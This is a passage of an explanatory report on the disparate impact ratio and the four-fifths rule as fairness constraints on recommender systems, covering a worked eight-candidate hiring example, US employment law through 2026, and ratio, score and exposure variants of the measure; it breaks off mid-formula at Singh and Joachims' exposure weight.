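# The disparate impact ratio and the four-fifths rule as constraints on recommender outputs, and their cost in utility

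## What a recommender produces and what a group constraint changes

A recommender system is software that picks a few items likely to suit a particular user from a collection too large to look through. Rampisela (2026), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, gives job openings, news articles, songs and films as common examples. The items can also be people, as when a recruiter describes a vacancy and the system returns a short list of candidates. When people, or the things they make and sell, compete for places on such a list, members of one group may get places more often than members of another. The disparate impact ratio compares the two groups by dividing the rate at which the system selects one by the rate at which it selects the other, so a ratio of one means equal rates. In US employment practice, a ratio below 0.8 is treated as a warning sign. Computer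 scientists have turned that threshold into a constraint, a condition that a recommender's outputs must meet even if the trained model would otherwise have produced different ones.

### From data to a short list

Training usually starts from records of what users did. Collaborative filtering, which Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, calls the dominant approach, uses only this behaviour, not users' demographics or items' attributes. The records form a table with a row for every user, a column for every item, and a 1 wherever the user clicked on, bought or commented on the item. Nearly all the cells are empty, and training produces a model that can fill each with a score. Matrix factorisation, a standard method, gives every user and every item a short vector of numbers, then scores a pair by multiplying their vectors entry by entry and adding the results. Graph-based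 recommenders learn similar vectors from the network of links between users and items.

*Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (Li and Hong, 2026) trains models of both kinds with Bayesian Personalized Ranking. This method takes one item that the user interacted with, with score s⁺, and one that the user did not, with score s⁻, and assigns a penalty of −ln σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and falls to 0.13 when the first is ahead by 2. Because the penalty depends only on the difference, adding 5 to every score of a given user would not change it, so this kind of training does not fix a natural zero for the scores. Shifting a user's scores this way does not affect how that user's items are sorted, but it can change the ratio of one group's average score to another's.

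Recommenders can compute scores in quite different ways. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model fine-tuned at the job site Indeed. The model takes a job's criteria and a candidate's profile and assigns a probability to each of five grades of relevance. The score is the average grade, weighted by those probabilities. For example, a candidate with a 10% probability of grade 3, 50% of grade 4 and 40% of grade 5 would score 4.3.

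After scoring the items, the system sorts them in descending order of score, which gives a ranking, and keeps the first k, the top-k list. Large systems do this in stages. Google's *Recommendation Systems Overview* describes three: a quick first step narrows the collection (on YouTube, from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands), a more precise model scores what remains and picks around ten, and a re-ranking step then adjusts the order, for instance to remove items the user has disliked. The scoring stage often uses several models. *From Models to Systems* (Hsu, DiCiccio and colleagues, 2024) describes a job-recommendation pipeline in which separate models estimate the probability that the user will view, click on or apply for a job, and a weighted sum of the estimates gives the final score. According to PPC Land, the published code for the feed of the social network X combines predictions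 into one relevance score, sorts the posts by final score and extracts the top k. Indeed's candidate-finding system retrieves thousands of candidates for a vacancy, scores them and passes the top ones to a final re-ranking step.

The cutoff after place k can separate candidates with nearly equal scores, because the candidate in place k is on the list and the one in place k + 1 is not. Recruiters can hardly do without a cutoff since, as *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a company can assess and interview only a limited number of people and wants a few names from a large pool. Places within the list also differ in value, because users look at the top more than the bottom. Researchers use the term "exposure" for the attention an item can expect from its place.

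### Eight candidates for four places

From here on, this report uses a small example. A recommender has scored eight candidates for a recruiter who will look at four of them. The eight are split equally between group A and group B, which could be two sexes or two ethnic groups.

| Place | Candidate | Score | Relevant | In the top four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1 | 0.90 | yes | yes |
| 2 | A2 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
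| 3 | B1 | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| 4 | A3 | 0.60 | yes | yes |
| 5 | A4 | 0.50 | no | no |
| 6 | B2 | 0.42 | no | no |
| 7 | B3 | 0.18 | no | no |
| 8 | B4 | 0.10 | no | no |

A candidate is relevant if they suit the job according to labels from a source other than the model, such as the outcome of past searches. The sorting does not use these labels. The model does as well as possible here, because the four relevant candidates fill the four places.

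The letters stand for values of a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age that is not supposed to count against anyone. B is the protected group, the one whose treatment we compare with that of the rest. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who get the favourable outcome, here a place in the top four. One of the four B candidates has a place, so B's selection rate is 1/4; A's is 3/4. Dividing B's rate by A's gives a disparate impact ratio of 0.33. In their survey of algorithmic fairness, Pessach and Shmueli (2020) write the requirement as a ratio of at least 1 − ε, where ε is the tolerance. A tolerance of 0.2 gives the four-fifths threshold of 0.8, far above the ratio in this example.

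A selection rate depends on which candidates the pool includes. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019), a paper on candidate search at LinkedIn, gives an example in which 32,000 men and 48,000 women qualify for a search and the first 100 results contain 20 men and 80 women. The selection rates are about 0.06% for men and 0.17% for women, a ratio of 0.375. The ratio could be quite different if the pool were everyone in the database rather than everyone who met the search criteria. The eight-candidate example has the same weakness, because its denominator omits any B candidates that an earlier retrieval step dropped.

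The list in this example deliberately contains no mistakes, yet it fails the test because the share of relevant candidates is 3/4 in A and 1/4 in B, the same as the selection rates. Pessach and Shmueli count this as a disadvantage of the measure, since a fully accurate classifier can look unfair when the groups differ in how many of their members have the positive outcome. But this objection depends on the labels being correct. The same survey lists historically biased human decisions among the causes of unfair models. If past recruiters marked down B candidates, B2 may suit the job perfectly well and still be labeled irrelevant. The ratio is 0.33 in either case because it doesn't use labels.

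### Whom the constraint protects

In the example, the constraint protects the candidates, whom the system recommends, and the recruiter is the user who receives the recommendations. A constraint could also protect the users. Burke calls those being recommended providers and those receiving recommendations consumers, and uses a job site to show that both can have a claim to fairness. The site might want men and women with similar qualifications to see jobs with similar salaries, which is fairness to consumers. It might also want jobs at minority-owned businesses to reach the most desirable candidates as often as jobs at white-owned ones, which is fairness to providers. Some systems raise only one of these concerns. If a bank recommends its own credit cards, only the consumers can be treated unfairly. On a microlending site such as Kiva, the lenders are in effect donors, and the concern is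 how the capital is spread across the partners who bring in the loan requests.

Fairness to users can conflict with fairness to creators. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (2025), a study of practitioners at large technology companies, gives the example of a platform that wants its recommendations to be equally accurate for every demographic group of users and also wants to give underrepresented creators more exposure.

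Most of the studies in the sections below concern the people and items that a system recommends, but the wider field does not clearly share this focus. *A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found that about 60% of the popularity-bias papers that address fairness concern users. Provider-side research is often about something other than sex or race. *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023) says that most of it deals with popularity bias, the disproportionate attention that already popular items receive. *Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2022), a survey of 157 papers, found experiments that group items by attributes with no legal protection, such as the price range of accommodation, usually to show that an algorithm would work if someone supplied the groups. Such experiments can test the arithmetic of a constraint, but they are weaker evidence of how much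 it would reduce utility in hiring.

A recommender can treat groups differently even without access to the protected attribute, because users' past behaviour can carry that attribute into the outputs. In *FaiRecSys*, Edizel, Bonchi and colleagues trained a matrix factorisation model on the forums in which Reddit users who had reported their gender had commented, but left gender out of the data. Women made up 90% of the commenters in a forum called MakeupAddiction and received 97% of the recommendations for it, while men made up 84% of the commenters in a forum on computer science careers and received 90% of its recommendations. The imbalance grew in 95% of the forums popular among women and in 87% of those popular among men. Edizel and colleagues allow that the effect might be specific to this model.

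### Three places to intervene

An operator who wants a higher ratio can change the training data (pre-processing), the training objective (in-processing) or the outputs (post-processing).

Changes to the data happen before training. *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) converts users' ratings to percentiles to counter a bias towards positive ratings. Pessach and Shmueli describe a method that shifts the features of the two groups to make their distributions more alike, with a parameter that ranges from 0 (no change) to 1 (as fair as the method can make it). Such changes work with any learning algorithm, but nobody knows in advance how accurate the resulting model will be. Changes to the objective take effect during training. A typical one adds a penalty that grows with the statistical dependence between the protected attribute and the predictions, so the operator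 can set the trade-off between fairness and accuracy directly. But this ties the fairness goal to the model, and as Li and Hong stress, a new goal requires retraining.

Changes to the outputs adjust a trained model's scores or lists without altering the model. The LinkedIn team chose this approach, for reasons that Geyik and colleagues give from experience. The same code works with any model that supplies the scores. Internet companies also tend to apply business rules after the model has run, such as dropping candidates who already work at the recruiter's own company, and these rules may undo a correction made earlier. A separate re-ranking service is also easier to add to an existing system than a new training procedure. For an operator who cannot retrain the model, changing the outputs is the only one of the three approaches available.

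The method can only work with the items it receives. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) note in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness* that the quality, diversity and scores of the items supplied by the underlying recommender constrain any later correction. If the retrieval step has passed on no B candidates, reordering cannot put one on the list. The operator also needs to know each candidate's group at the moment of decision, which privacy rules or the law may prevent. Finally, the method may treat two candidates who differ only by group differently, which Pessach and Shmueli regard as potentially discriminatory in itself.

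In the eight-candidate example, changing the outputs means giving at least one of A's three places to B2, B3 or B4. With four places and four candidates in each group, going from one B candidate to two raises the ratio from 0.33 to 1, so a recruiter who insists on at least 0.8 ends up with equal selection rates. The swap with the smallest drop in score replaces A3, a relevant candidate with a score of 0.60, with B2, who scores 0.42 and is labelled not relevant. According to *Fairness in Recommender Systems*, the standard worry about parity between groups is that it may pass over a better qualified person from outside the protected group. An operator could also raise the scores of everyone in group B before sorting, but that changes the scores of candidates who were never near the cutoff.

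The question is what must change in a recommender's outputs to raise the ratio, and what that change costs in utility. The cost can mean how far the outputs move from those of the unconstrained model, which is the trained recommender before the ratio constraint is applied. It can also mean how much worse the list gets at putting relevant candidates first.

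## The four-fifths rule in employment law and its standing in 2026

The threshold of 0.8 comes from guidelines that four US government agencies issued in 1978 for hiring tests and other selection procedures. As an employment rule, it has no legal force over a recommender of films or songs. A system that decides which candidates a recruiter sees is much closer to the procedures the agencies meant to cover. Even in hiring, a ratio below 0.8 does not by itself mean that an employer has broken the law. An employer who raises the ratio by changing outcomes according to group may break the law by doing so.

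### From Griggs to the Uniform Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. At first it was unclear how this applied to a test that treats everyone alike but that one group passes much less often. The Supreme Court took up the question in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. (1971). According to the Justice Department Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the company required a high school education or a pass in a general intelligence test, and both requirements fell more heavily on Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court still ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination disparate impact,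 to distinguish it from disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of their group.

The Court did not say how large a difference between groups had to be. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the four-fifths figure to guidance that California issued in 1972, and found no official reason for it. An account of the meeting behind that guidance describes two compromises. Some of those present wanted a statistical test as the first step, but the state's enforcement staff could not run one. One camp wanted a threshold of 70% and another wanted 90%, so they settled on 80%.

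In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission, the Department of Labor and the Department of Justice adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the Guidelines, a procedure with an "adverse impact" on a group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it by showing evidence that it measures or predicts job performance. Validation is expensive, so the definition of adverse impact matters a great deal. Section 1607.4(D) in title 29 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) compares the selection rate of each race, sex or ethnic group with that of the group with the highest rate. The agencies generally regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest as evidence of adverse impact, and generally do not regard a rate above that threshold as such evidence.

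Raghavan and Kim, in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, give the example of a firm that selects 67% of Black applicants and 90% of white applicants. The ratio of these rates is 74%, which is below the 80% threshold. To reach it, the firm would have had to select 72% of the Black applicants (0.8 × 90%), or five more people if each group had 100 applicants.

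Under the same section of the Guidelines, a difference that satisfies the four-fifths rule can still be adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A difference that violates the rule might not be adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if special recruiting efforts have made the applicant pool unusual.

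Raghavan and Kim use two hypothetical firms to show why small numbers matter. Each hires 30% of the men and 20% of the women who apply, a ratio of 0.67, but one has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten. If the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, the rule would have indicated adverse impact against men. In a standard test for the difference between two proportions, the p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance were at work) is about 0.61 for the small firm and 0.10 for the large one. Both are above the usual cutoff of 0.05, so even 200 applicants may be too few to distinguish a ratio of 0.67 from chance. The firm that selected 67 and 90 out of 100 would have a p-value below 0.001.

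The ratio of 0.33 in the eight-candidate example is almost no evidence of disparate impact, because drawing four of the eight names at random would give one group or the other at least three of the four places in 34 of the 70 possible draws (49%). An agency would need the results of many such searches before it could conclude much from the ratio.

### The three steps of a disparate impact case

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, and a case now has up to three steps.

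A plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. Figures for the whole workforce are not enough. In Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a case that compared the share of nonwhite workers in a salmon cannery's unskilled jobs with their share in its other jobs, and required the plaintiffs to identify the practice responsible. The Court has described the four-fifths rule as no more than a rule of thumb for the courts, which mostly rely on tests of statistical significance. According to Raghavan and Kim, a ratio below four-fifths is sometimes enough to meet this first requirement, but not always, particularly with small samples, and a ratio above it does not automatically clear the employer.

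The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The 1991 Act put this burden of proof on the employer, overriding the part of Wards Cove that had left it with the plaintiff. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs equally well with less disparate impact.

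If the eight-candidate ratio of 0.33 persisted over thousands of searches, the employer would probably lose at the first step. At the second, it could reply that the list contained no mistakes. The strength of that reply depends on the labels, and it is weak if they record whom past recruiters preferred.

The third step makes the loss of quality from a constraint legally relevant. A recommender that ranked relevant candidates as well as the current one, with a ratio closer to one, could be the alternative the employer should have adopted. One that ranked them noticeably worse would probably not qualify, because the alternative has to be equally effective. Watkins and Chen describe a similar process in lending, where a bank that finds a less discriminatory model while preparing its defence has to use it and restart the assessment. A measurement of how much quality a recommender loses at a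 given ratio could therefore serve as evidence for either side.

The stage at which the ratio is measured also matters. In Connecticut v. Teal (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that the final result excused the test. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the candidates who failed the test went no further. A recommender with several stages seems open to the same objection if an early retrieval step drops most of group B, since a balanced final list doesn't help those already dropped.

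### A screening number or a design target

Computer scientists turned this rule of thumb into a definition. Watkins and Chen quote the version introduced by Feldman and colleagues, under which a data set "has disparate impact" whenever the minority's selection rate divided by the majority's is 0.8 or less. They object that this takes one optional part of the first step and gives it the name of the whole legal process. The definition leaves out the choice of comparison population, the significance test, the search for a cause, the employer's justification and the possible alternatives. Developers of fairness software then built the metric into their toolkits, where a user can compute it without considering any of these.

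The metric also differs from the Guidelines by fixing the advantaged group in advance, whereas the Guidelines compare every group with whichever has the highest rate. If three of the four places in the example went to B and one to A, B's rate divided by A's would be 3 and the list would pass. Under the Guidelines, the list would fail because A's rate would be a third of B's. The p-rule avoids this problem by always dividing the smaller rate by the larger.

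Raghavan and Kim are more concerned about developers using the ratio as an objective. A court reviews decisions that an employer has already made, and the selection rates may be most of the evidence it has. A developer who trains or adjusts a model until it passes uses the ratio to shape those decisions, and can pass in ways that help nobody. In the eight-candidate example, giving A3's place to B4, who has little chance of getting the job, raises the ratio just as much as giving it to B2. Raghavan and Kim want developers to keep comparing selection rates but to combine the comparison with other tests, because someone who is still building a model has access to information that a court will not have later.

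There is still a reasonable case for a simple number. When the agencies issued the Guidelines, the EEOC faced up to 80,000 investigations a year, by one estimate from the time, and had to choose among them. The questions and answers that accompanied the Guidelines describe the rule as a practical way to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies. Anyone who has the counts can calculate the ratio without a statistician or a model of job performance.

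The ratio also has an advantage over significance tests when samples are large, because almost any difference is then statistically significant. This matters more for recommenders than it did for employers in 1978. If a system shortlists 50% of 10,000 men and 48% of 10,000 women, the p-value is about 0.005, but the ratio is 0.96 and few people would call the difference serious. A large platform could produce such results every day. Some courts therefore also ask whether a difference is practically significant, and occasionally use the four-fifths ratio to decide. The ratio is useful for deciding which differences to investigate, but its history gives much less support for using 0.8 as a constraint, since nobody chose that number by weighing the burden of meeting it.

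### The legal risk of correcting the ratio

An employer that changes results because of a low ratio can be sued by the people who lose out. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters examinations for promotion. On the captain's examination, 64% of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates, a ratio of 0.59. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit, and a group of mostly white firefighters who had done well sued. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), the Supreme Court held that the city had discriminated against them by race. An employer may override results on racial grounds only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A large statistical disparity is not enough, even if it fails the four-fifths rule. The city also needed strong evidence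 that the examinations were not job-related or that it had refused an equally good alternative.

The 1991 Act contains a more specific prohibition, at 42 USC 2000e-2(l). An employer selecting or referring candidates for a job or promotion may not adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to the US Employment Service's practice of converting aptitude test scores into percentiles within each racial group before passing them to employers. Group rescaling, which multiplies all the scores in a group by one constant, closely resembles this practice if the groups are races or sexes and the scores rank job candidates. A separate cutoff for each group would be no safer. It is not settled whether a recommender's score is an "employment-related test",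 but an operator would be unwise to assume that it isn't.

Ricci leaves employers more room to make changes before a test is given. The Court said that an employer may consider, at that stage, how to design the test so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. By analogy, an operator who chooses training data or an objective with the ratio in mind, and then applies the finished model to everyone alike, is probably in a better legal position than one who moves particular candidates up or down a list. Post-processing therefore seems to be the most legally risky of the three approaches for hiring in the United States, despite the engineering reasons for using it.

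Even the earlier changes may not be legally safe for much longer. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that an action that is neutral on its face is still intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The Supreme Court may soon address this question, having agreed on 19 October 2026 to hear a case about four selective middle schools in Maryland (Balingit, 2026, *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*). Parents say the district designed a race-neutral admissions policy to admit fewer Asian American children. The lower courts dismissed the suit because Asian American children were still getting in at higher rates than the applicant pool would suggest. The parents reply that this comparison is not enough.

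The choice of comparison also matters for a constrained recommender. In the eight-candidate example, raising the ratio to one takes group A from three places to two. Group A has one place fewer than in the unconstrained list, but its half of the places still matches its half of the candidate pool. Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* notes that the ruling could affect how disparate impact works in employment.

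### The federal position in December 2026

The federal government has been withdrawing from disparate impact since April 2025, when President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact liability, on the ground that such liability creates a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for recipients of federal money. The Education Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) abandoned disparate impact in the summer of 2026. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the FTC argued that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make race-based decisions.

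The opinion that the Office of Legal Counsel sent to the EEOC on 9 June 2026 bears most directly on the four-fifths rule. It concludes that the Uniform Guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The office would treat aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements as presumptively job-related. It would also require every plaintiff to identify an equally effective alternative, which normally matters only after the employer has justified the practice.

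The argument about incentives is a serious one, since a four-fifths constraint on a hiring recommender does what the office fears employers will do. It less clearly justifies the remedy, because an employer can also respond to a low ratio by checking whether its test measures anything useful, as the Guidelines ask. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, makes this point about AI screening tools in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, arguing that the question to ask of any such tool is whether it measures what the job requires. Other former agency leaders call the opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026).

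The opinion did not change the law. It binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor an act of Congress, as Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* points out. But the EEOC has been acting on similar views. In July 2026 it rescinded its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, which had described when an employer that found an adverse impact could respond with measures that considered race or sex. Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend themselves by saying they relied on those guidelines in good faith. An operator who adjusts a recommender's list by group has therefore lost one possible defence.

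The law firm Ogletree Deakins describes two proposals to cut back the Uniform Guidelines. One would rescind the interpretive parts, which include the four-fifths rule, and the other would end the duty to keep records that allow an analysis of selections by race, sex and ethnicity. The EEOC's timetable scheduled the first for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review in October. By early December there was no public sign that the EEOC had completed the rescission, so the four-fifths rule was apparently still part of the Guidelines, though probably not for long.

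The loss of the records could matter more in practice than the loss of the four-fifths threshold. Anyone can still calculate the ratio without the threshold, but only if the employer has recorded who applied and who was selected. *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection after 60 years* (Olson and Savage, 2026) reports that the EEOC has also proposed to stop collecting the annual reports on workforce sex and race that larger companies have had to file since 1966. Those reports cover current employees, so they can't be used to calculate selection rates, but the agency has used them to decide what to investigate.

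### What remains in statute and in state and city rules

Title VII still prohibits unjustified disparate impact, and workers and state agencies can still bring cases. The four-fifths rule has never been part of the statute. Ogletree Deakins expects that rescission would mainly deprive employers of an official method for proving that a test is job-related, and says it is unclear whether courts would keep using the Guidelines' principles. The EEOC has said that its action would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The Labor Department's copy was still in the eCFR in June 2026, as *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), although it rests partly on an executive order that has since been revoked.

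Some states have moved in the opposite direction. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 bars employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever the intent. Under California regulations in force since October 2025, evidence that an employer tested or failed to test an automated system for bias is relevant to a discrimination claim.

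New York City has gone furthest in writing the ratio into law. Local Law 144 of 2021, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The auditor must report an "impact ratio" for each sex, each racial or ethnic category and each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the ratio is the category's selection rate divided by that of the most selected category, as in the federal Guidelines. If the tool scores people, the ratio is the share of the category that scores above the median of the whole sample, divided by the highest such share for any category.

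For the eight candidates, the median score is 0.55. Three of the four A candidates and one of the four B candidates score above it, so B's impact ratio is 0.33, the same as for the top four. The employer would have to publish that figure but could keep using the tool, because the city's law sets no minimum ratio. A rejected candidate could still use the figure as a starting point for a case under Title VII.

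## How the ratio is computed for selections, scores and ranked lists

The ratio between groups can differ widely depending on whether it is computed from selections, scores or positions in a ranking. In the eight-candidate example, dividing B's figure by A's gives 0.33 for places in the top four, 0.50 for average scores and about 0.61 for average exposure. Only the first compares selection rates, as the four-fifths rule does. Researchers who apply the 0.8 threshold to scores or exposure are extending it to quantities that the agencies behind the rule never considered.

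### Yes-or-no outputs

In symbols, with d = 1 for a selected candidate and d = 0 for any other, the disparate impact ratio is

P(d = 1 | protected group) / P(d = 1 | comparison group).

The formal definition comes from *Certifying and removing disparate impact* by Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014). It counts a ratio of exactly 0.8 as disparate impact, which is slightly stricter than the federal Guidelines. The formula has hardly changed since. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies it with the same threshold to software that screens job applicants.

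Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2015), in *Fairness Constraints*, wrote the requirement so that it protects both groups. They credit the idea to Biddle's 2005 guide to employment testing, and they require that

min(rate 1 / rate 2, rate 2 / rate 1) ≥ p/100.

The p-rule lies between 0 and 1, and p = 80 gives the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. It does not show which group has the lower rate, so an operator still has to look at the two rates.

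Both versions depend only on who gets a place. A1's score could drop from 0.90 to 0.61 without affecting either, because A1 would still be in the top four. This makes the p-rule hard to use in training. It doesn't change unless someone crosses the decision boundary, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. It is also not a convex function of the model's parameters, so the optimiser can settle on a poor solution. Zafar and colleagues therefore constrained the covariance between group membership and a person's signed distance from the boundary. That covariance is zero when the two groups have the same average signed distance, so the constraint applies to average scores and doesn't guarantee equal selection rates.

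### Dividing the rates or subtracting them

Suppose one system selects 80% of one group and 60% of another, while a second system selects 40% and 30%. The ratio is 0.75 for both systems, but the gap is 20 percentage points in the first and 10 in the second. Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Prior Signal Editing for Graph Filter Posterior Fairness Constraints*, use this example to explain why they prefer the ratio. They interpret scores as selection probabilities multiplied by an unknown constant, which changes the difference between groups but not the ratio.

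Yeh, Metevier and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing the Relationship Between Difference and Ratio-Based Fairness Metrics*, worked out how the two measures are related. If M is the larger of the two rates,

1 − p-rule = difference / M.

Since M is at most 1, the p-rule's shortfall from 1 is at least as large as the difference between the rates. A p-rule of 0.8 or more therefore guarantees a difference of at most 0.2. A small difference guarantees very little about the ratio. For example, rates of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only 0.01, but their p-rule is 0.5. Yeh and colleagues conclude that meeting one constraint does not guarantee meeting the other, though their own algebra shows that the ratio constraint does imply the difference constraint when the tolerances are equal. This no longer holds if the limit on the difference is tighter. Rates of 1.0 and 0.8 have a p-rule of 0.8 but violate a difference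 limit of 0.1.

The distinction between the ratio and the difference matters for recommenders because they usually select a tiny share of a large pool. In the LinkedIn example, where men have 20 of the first 100 places, the ratio is 0.375 but the difference is about 0.1 percentage points. Even if all 100 places went to men, the difference would be only about 0.3 points, so a limit on the difference would have to be extremely tight to have any effect. The small difference does, however, reflect how few people the disparity directly affects. With equal selection rates, men would have had 40 places, which is 20 more out of 32,000 men.

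Yeh and colleagues asked the research groups behind five papers why they had trained their models with the difference, and all five had simply followed earlier work. Yeh and colleagues recommend the ratio unless an application gives a specific reason to use the difference, and ideally would like to see both. Their experiments compared error rates and accuracy, not selection rates, but the algebra holds for any two numbers between 0 and 1.

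The difference in selection rates is also related to how much a list reveals about group membership. If someone guesses that everyone on the short list belongs to A and everyone else to B, the formulas that Feldman and colleagues give imply that the average of the two groups' error rates is 1/2 minus half the difference in selection rates. This average is 25% for the eight candidates, compared with 50% for a coin toss. In the LinkedIn example it is 49.95%, despite a similar ratio. Feldman and colleagues prove that a ratio of 0.8 or less always makes the group predictable to some extent, but the guaranteed improvement over a coin toss shrinks to zero as the protected group's selection rate approaches zero.

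### Average scores and shares of the total score

Some recommenders produce scores that other software will use, with no fixed number of places. Krasanakis, Papadopoulos and Kompatsiaris, in *Applying Fairness Constraints on Graph Node Ranks under Personalization Bias*, extended the p-rule to this case by treating the scores as if they ran a lottery. Suppose the system selects candidate i with probability c × rᵢ, where rᵢ is the candidate's score and c is a positive constant. The expected selection rate of a group with n members is then

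(c × r₁ + c × r₂ + … + c × rₙ) / n = c × (the group's average score).

In the example, A's average score is 0.70 and B's is 0.35. The constant c cancels, so the ratio is (c × 0.35) / (c × 0.70) = 0.50. The original version set c to one divided by the highest score, which makes the top candidate certain to win. *Graph Neural Network Surrogates of Fair Graph Filtering* (Krasanakis and Papadopoulos, 2023) leaves c unspecified because it doesn't affect the ratio. With c = 4/4.2, the lottery would fill four places on average, 2.67 from A and 1.33 from B.

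The result is the score p-rule, the smaller average score divided by the larger. It changes whenever any score changes, so an optimiser can use it, and it needs no cut-off. But a recommender that shows the top four selects by rank, so B2, with a score of 0.42, has no chance of being shown, although it would have a 40% chance in the lottery just described. This is why the score p-rule is 0.50 when the selection ratio is 0.33.

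The cancellation also applies only to multiplication. Adding 5 to all eight scores leaves the ranking unchanged but raises the averages to 5.70 and 5.35 and the score p-rule to 0.94, above the 0.8 threshold. Squaring the scores also leaves the ranking unchanged but lowers the score p-rule to 0.34. The measure therefore makes sense only if zero is a meaningful score and a score twice as high means about twice as much. This is plausible for many graph-based scores, which cannot be negative, but much less so for a model trained with Bayesian Personalized Ranking, which fixes only the differences between a user's scores.

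PageRank scores, for example, have a natural zero. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, scores each node of a network by how often a random walker visits it. The walker usually follows a link and occasionally jumps to a node chosen at random. The scores add up to 1. Tsioutsiouliklis, Pitoura and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Aware PageRank*, call a version of the algorithm φ-fair if the protected group's scores add up to φ, a share fixed in advance. They suggest that φ could follow the 80% rule or equal the group's share of the nodes. Their targeted version fixes the protected group's share of the total score within a chosen subset of nodes, such as the authors in one male-dominated field.

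If φ equals the group's share of the population, φ-fairness is the same condition as a score p-rule of one. More generally, if the protected group has n_B members and the lower average score, and the other group has n_A members,

score p-rule = (φ × n_A) / ((1 − φ) × n_B).

Group B holds 1.40 of the total score of 4.20, so φ is 1/3 and the formula again gives 0.50. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos also solve the equation for φ. B would need 44% of the total score for a score p-rule of 0.8, and 50% for a score p-rule of 1. A group that makes up a tenth of the pool would need 8.2% for a score p-rule of 0.8. The two constraints still differ in form, because φ-fairness requires an exact share and a score p-rule of at least 0.8 allows a range.

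Neither constraint restricts how a group's total is divided among its members. *FairRARI* (Kariotakis and Konar, 2026) demonstrates the problem on a network with two groups of nodes. Ordinary PageRank gave one group 47% of the total score, and the target for that group was set at 90%. A method that changes the finished scores as little as possible met the target but gave 37 of the other group's 49 nodes a score of zero. The paper's own method met the same target without giving any node a zero. The paper also extends φ-fairness to more than two groups and proposes a separate criterion that sets minimum scores.

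If both groups have rates or scores of zero, the ratio is 0/0. Papers handle this case differently, which can mislead anyone comparing their results. Krasanakis and Papadopoulos set the score p-rule to 0, the worst possible value, whereas Yeh and colleagues treat two zero rates as perfectly fair.

### Exposure in a ranked list

The selection ratio treats first place and fourth place alike. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, take position into account by giving place j a weight of

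1 / log₂(1 + j).

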